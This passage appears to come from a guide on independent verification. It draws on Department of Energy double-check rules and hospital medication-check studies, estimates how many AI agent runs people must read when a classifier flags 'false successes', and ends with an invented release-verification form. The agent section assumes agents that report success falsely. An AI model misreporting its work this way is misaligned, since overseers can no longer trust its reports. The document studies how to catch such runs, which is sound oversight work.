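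The Department of Energy also prefers checking the equipment directly to reading the control panel, because a faulty sensor or display can make an indicator light wrong, and some of these failures went unnoticed for a long time. Indirect signs can also mislead. Voltage on a circuit doesn't prove that a particular breaker is closed if the circuit has another power supply. Similarly, a website that still works is weak evidence that the new version is running.

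The guide says a verifier who finds a discrepancy should stop and tell the supervisor without correcting anything. The verifier may be the one who is wrong, so the supervisor investigates and approves any change. This rule also suits deployments, where a hurried correction can spread the fault, as the rollback at Knight Capital did.

In one case in the guide, the second person had to check the inputs. Before starting a reactor, staff calculate the control-rod position at which the chain reaction should sustain itself. In at least two incidents, nobody noticed an error in this calculation until the start-up was under way. The department then required two independent calculations. If staff use a computer program, two people have to determine its inputs separately, because running it twice on the same wrong inputs would give the same wrong answer.

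The department's guide lets staff skip verification for components that wouldn't affect the system if they were in the wrong position, and for those whose wrong position an operator would notice immediately. If a check would expose the verifier to significant radiation, staff should find another method. A software team can exempt changes on the same grounds, such as a new colour on an internal page or a change whose failure would set off a reliable alarm within seconds.

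The Department of Energy now lists the guide as archived. Its advice is sensible, but its only support for the claim that double-checking reduces incidents is a reference to "industry experience", without figures. It also says that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. That is probably true if they are independent, but independence is hard to achieve.

### What hospitals have learned from double checks

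Hospitals have more data on this. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, particularly if the wrong dose would be dangerous. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found thirteen studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often staff followed the policy. None of the thirteen examined whether double-checking changed how much medication harmed patients.

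An older study found a small benefit from double-checking medicines. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* calls it a classic comparison and gives the error rates as 2.12 per 1,000 medicines after a double check and 2.98 after a single check. If the extra check caused the whole difference, preventing one error took about 1,160 extra checks. The researchers who ran the study questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically.

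The way nurses perform the check may explain some of the weak results. In a primed check, the second nurse learns the first nurse's answer before working out their own. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses at work with children in hospital. Primed checks were very common, but they did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check. The study was large for direct observation, covering 298 nurses and more than 1,500 patients, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary from PCHSS, the Australian research centre where Westbrook works.

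This is the best reason to hide the expected value from a deployment's verifier, but it doesn't prove that hiding it works. Only three of the thirteen studies in the 2019 review reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so truly independent checks have had little testing.

Nurses also skip the check. In the studies the review covered, they did it for 52 to 97 per cent of doses. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen studies and found practical causes, including interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses skipped it because they thought the risk was low. Two checkers may also each rely on the other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one.

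Zhao and colleagues point out that studies often count a double check as done because somebody documented it, which doesn't show how carefully the second nurse looked. A signature on a release form has the same limitation. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid drugs, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. They checked the dosage most often, but only 48 per cent of them did so.

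Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems have improved adherence in some hospitals, but Zhao and colleagues found few evaluations, with inconsistent results. They recommend requiring independent checks for higher-risk situations and giving staff the time and space to do them.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that the 2019 review is no reason for hospitals to abandon the checks, but that they should choose carefully where to use them. Weak studies can't show that independent checks are useless. But the hospital evidence gives a software company little reason to require a second signature on every release. Its verifiers will probably do better work if they check only a few risky releases and have enough time for each.

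### How many agent runs people would have to read

The same limits apply to people who review the work of AI agents. If Advani's text classifier chooses which runs they read, its published rates allow an estimate of the workload. The table again starts from 1,000 runs with about 70 false successes, and it assumes that reviewers recognise each one they see:

| Share of runs flagged | Runs to review | False successes found | False successes missed | Extra reviews for each extra one found |
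|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 36 | 34 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 19 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 200 | 62 | 8 | 8.3 |

If each review takes five minutes, checking a flagged 10 per cent of runs takes about eight hours per thousand runs. If 20 per cent are flagged, the reviewer spends twice as long and finds 12 more false successes. Reviewing the remaining 800 runs would take another 67 hours and uncover about eight more.

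How many runs a person should read depends on the cost of missing a false success. At a 10 per cent flag rate, about 2 per cent of the unread runs are false successes. If each of these leads to a complaint that costs the shop £25 to put right, the expected loss is about 54p per unread run, less than the cost of five minutes' work. If the agent moves large sums of money, 2 per cent is far too high.

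The results could be worse than the table suggests when the work is unfamiliar. Reviewers will also miss some false successes. If they recognise only 70 per cent of the false successes they review, they will find 35 of the 50 in the middle row. They should open the customer's order or the payment record before they read the agent's message.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of the runs that the classifier didn't flag. Based on the table, a sample of 150 from the 900 unflagged runs should contain about three false successes. Finding ten would suggest that the classifier doesn't suit this work and misses more false successes than the table indicates.

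If a script can look up the outcome, as it can for a refund, it should check all 1,000 runs. People then handle the runs marked "unknown" and the questions the script can't answer, such as whether the agent treated the customer fairly.

### A form for one deployment

This form covers the release that introduces free delivery on orders over £30. The person responsible for the release fills in the expected values beforehand. The verifier gets a copy without those values, and sees them and the automatic results only after writing down the readings. The names and readings are invented.

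| Before the release | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Free delivery on orders over £30, revision `4f2c9e1b...` |
| Source of the requirement | The sales department's signed decision, not the release notes |
| Reason for a human check | First change to delivery charges, and the wording has no automatic test |
| Who acted | A coding agent, on instructions from Priya Nair |
| Verifier | Tom Ellis, who did not work on the change |
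| Verifier's access | Customer test account and read-only settings page, with authority to stop the release |
| Deadline | 14:30 |

| Question | Where Tom looked | Observed value | Expected value, seen afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does delivery cost on a £35 basket? | Production shop, new browser session | £0 at 14:10 | £0 | Met |
| What does delivery cost on a £25 basket? | Production shop, new browser session | £4 at 14:11 | £4 | Met |
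| What delivery charge does the confirmation e-mail for the £35 test order show? | Test customer's inbox | No e-mail at 14:13, then £0 at 14:17 | £0 | Unknown, then met |
| Above what order value does the delivery page promise free delivery? | Public delivery page | £35 at 14:18 | £30 | Not met |
| What is the refund limit? | Production settings page | £50 at 14:19 | £50 | Met |

| Decision | Entry |
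|---|---|
| Automatic results, seen after the readings | Met at 14:12 for the cluster, the image digest and all eight servers |
| Action at 14:20 | Tom stopped the release, told the release manager, Ana Costa, and changed nothing himself |
| Repair | Ana confirmed the £30 limit with sales and approved a correction to the delivery page |
| Second reading | The delivery page said £30 at 14:26, and both baskets showed the same charges as before |
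| Final verdict | Met at 14:28, signed by Tom Ellis |
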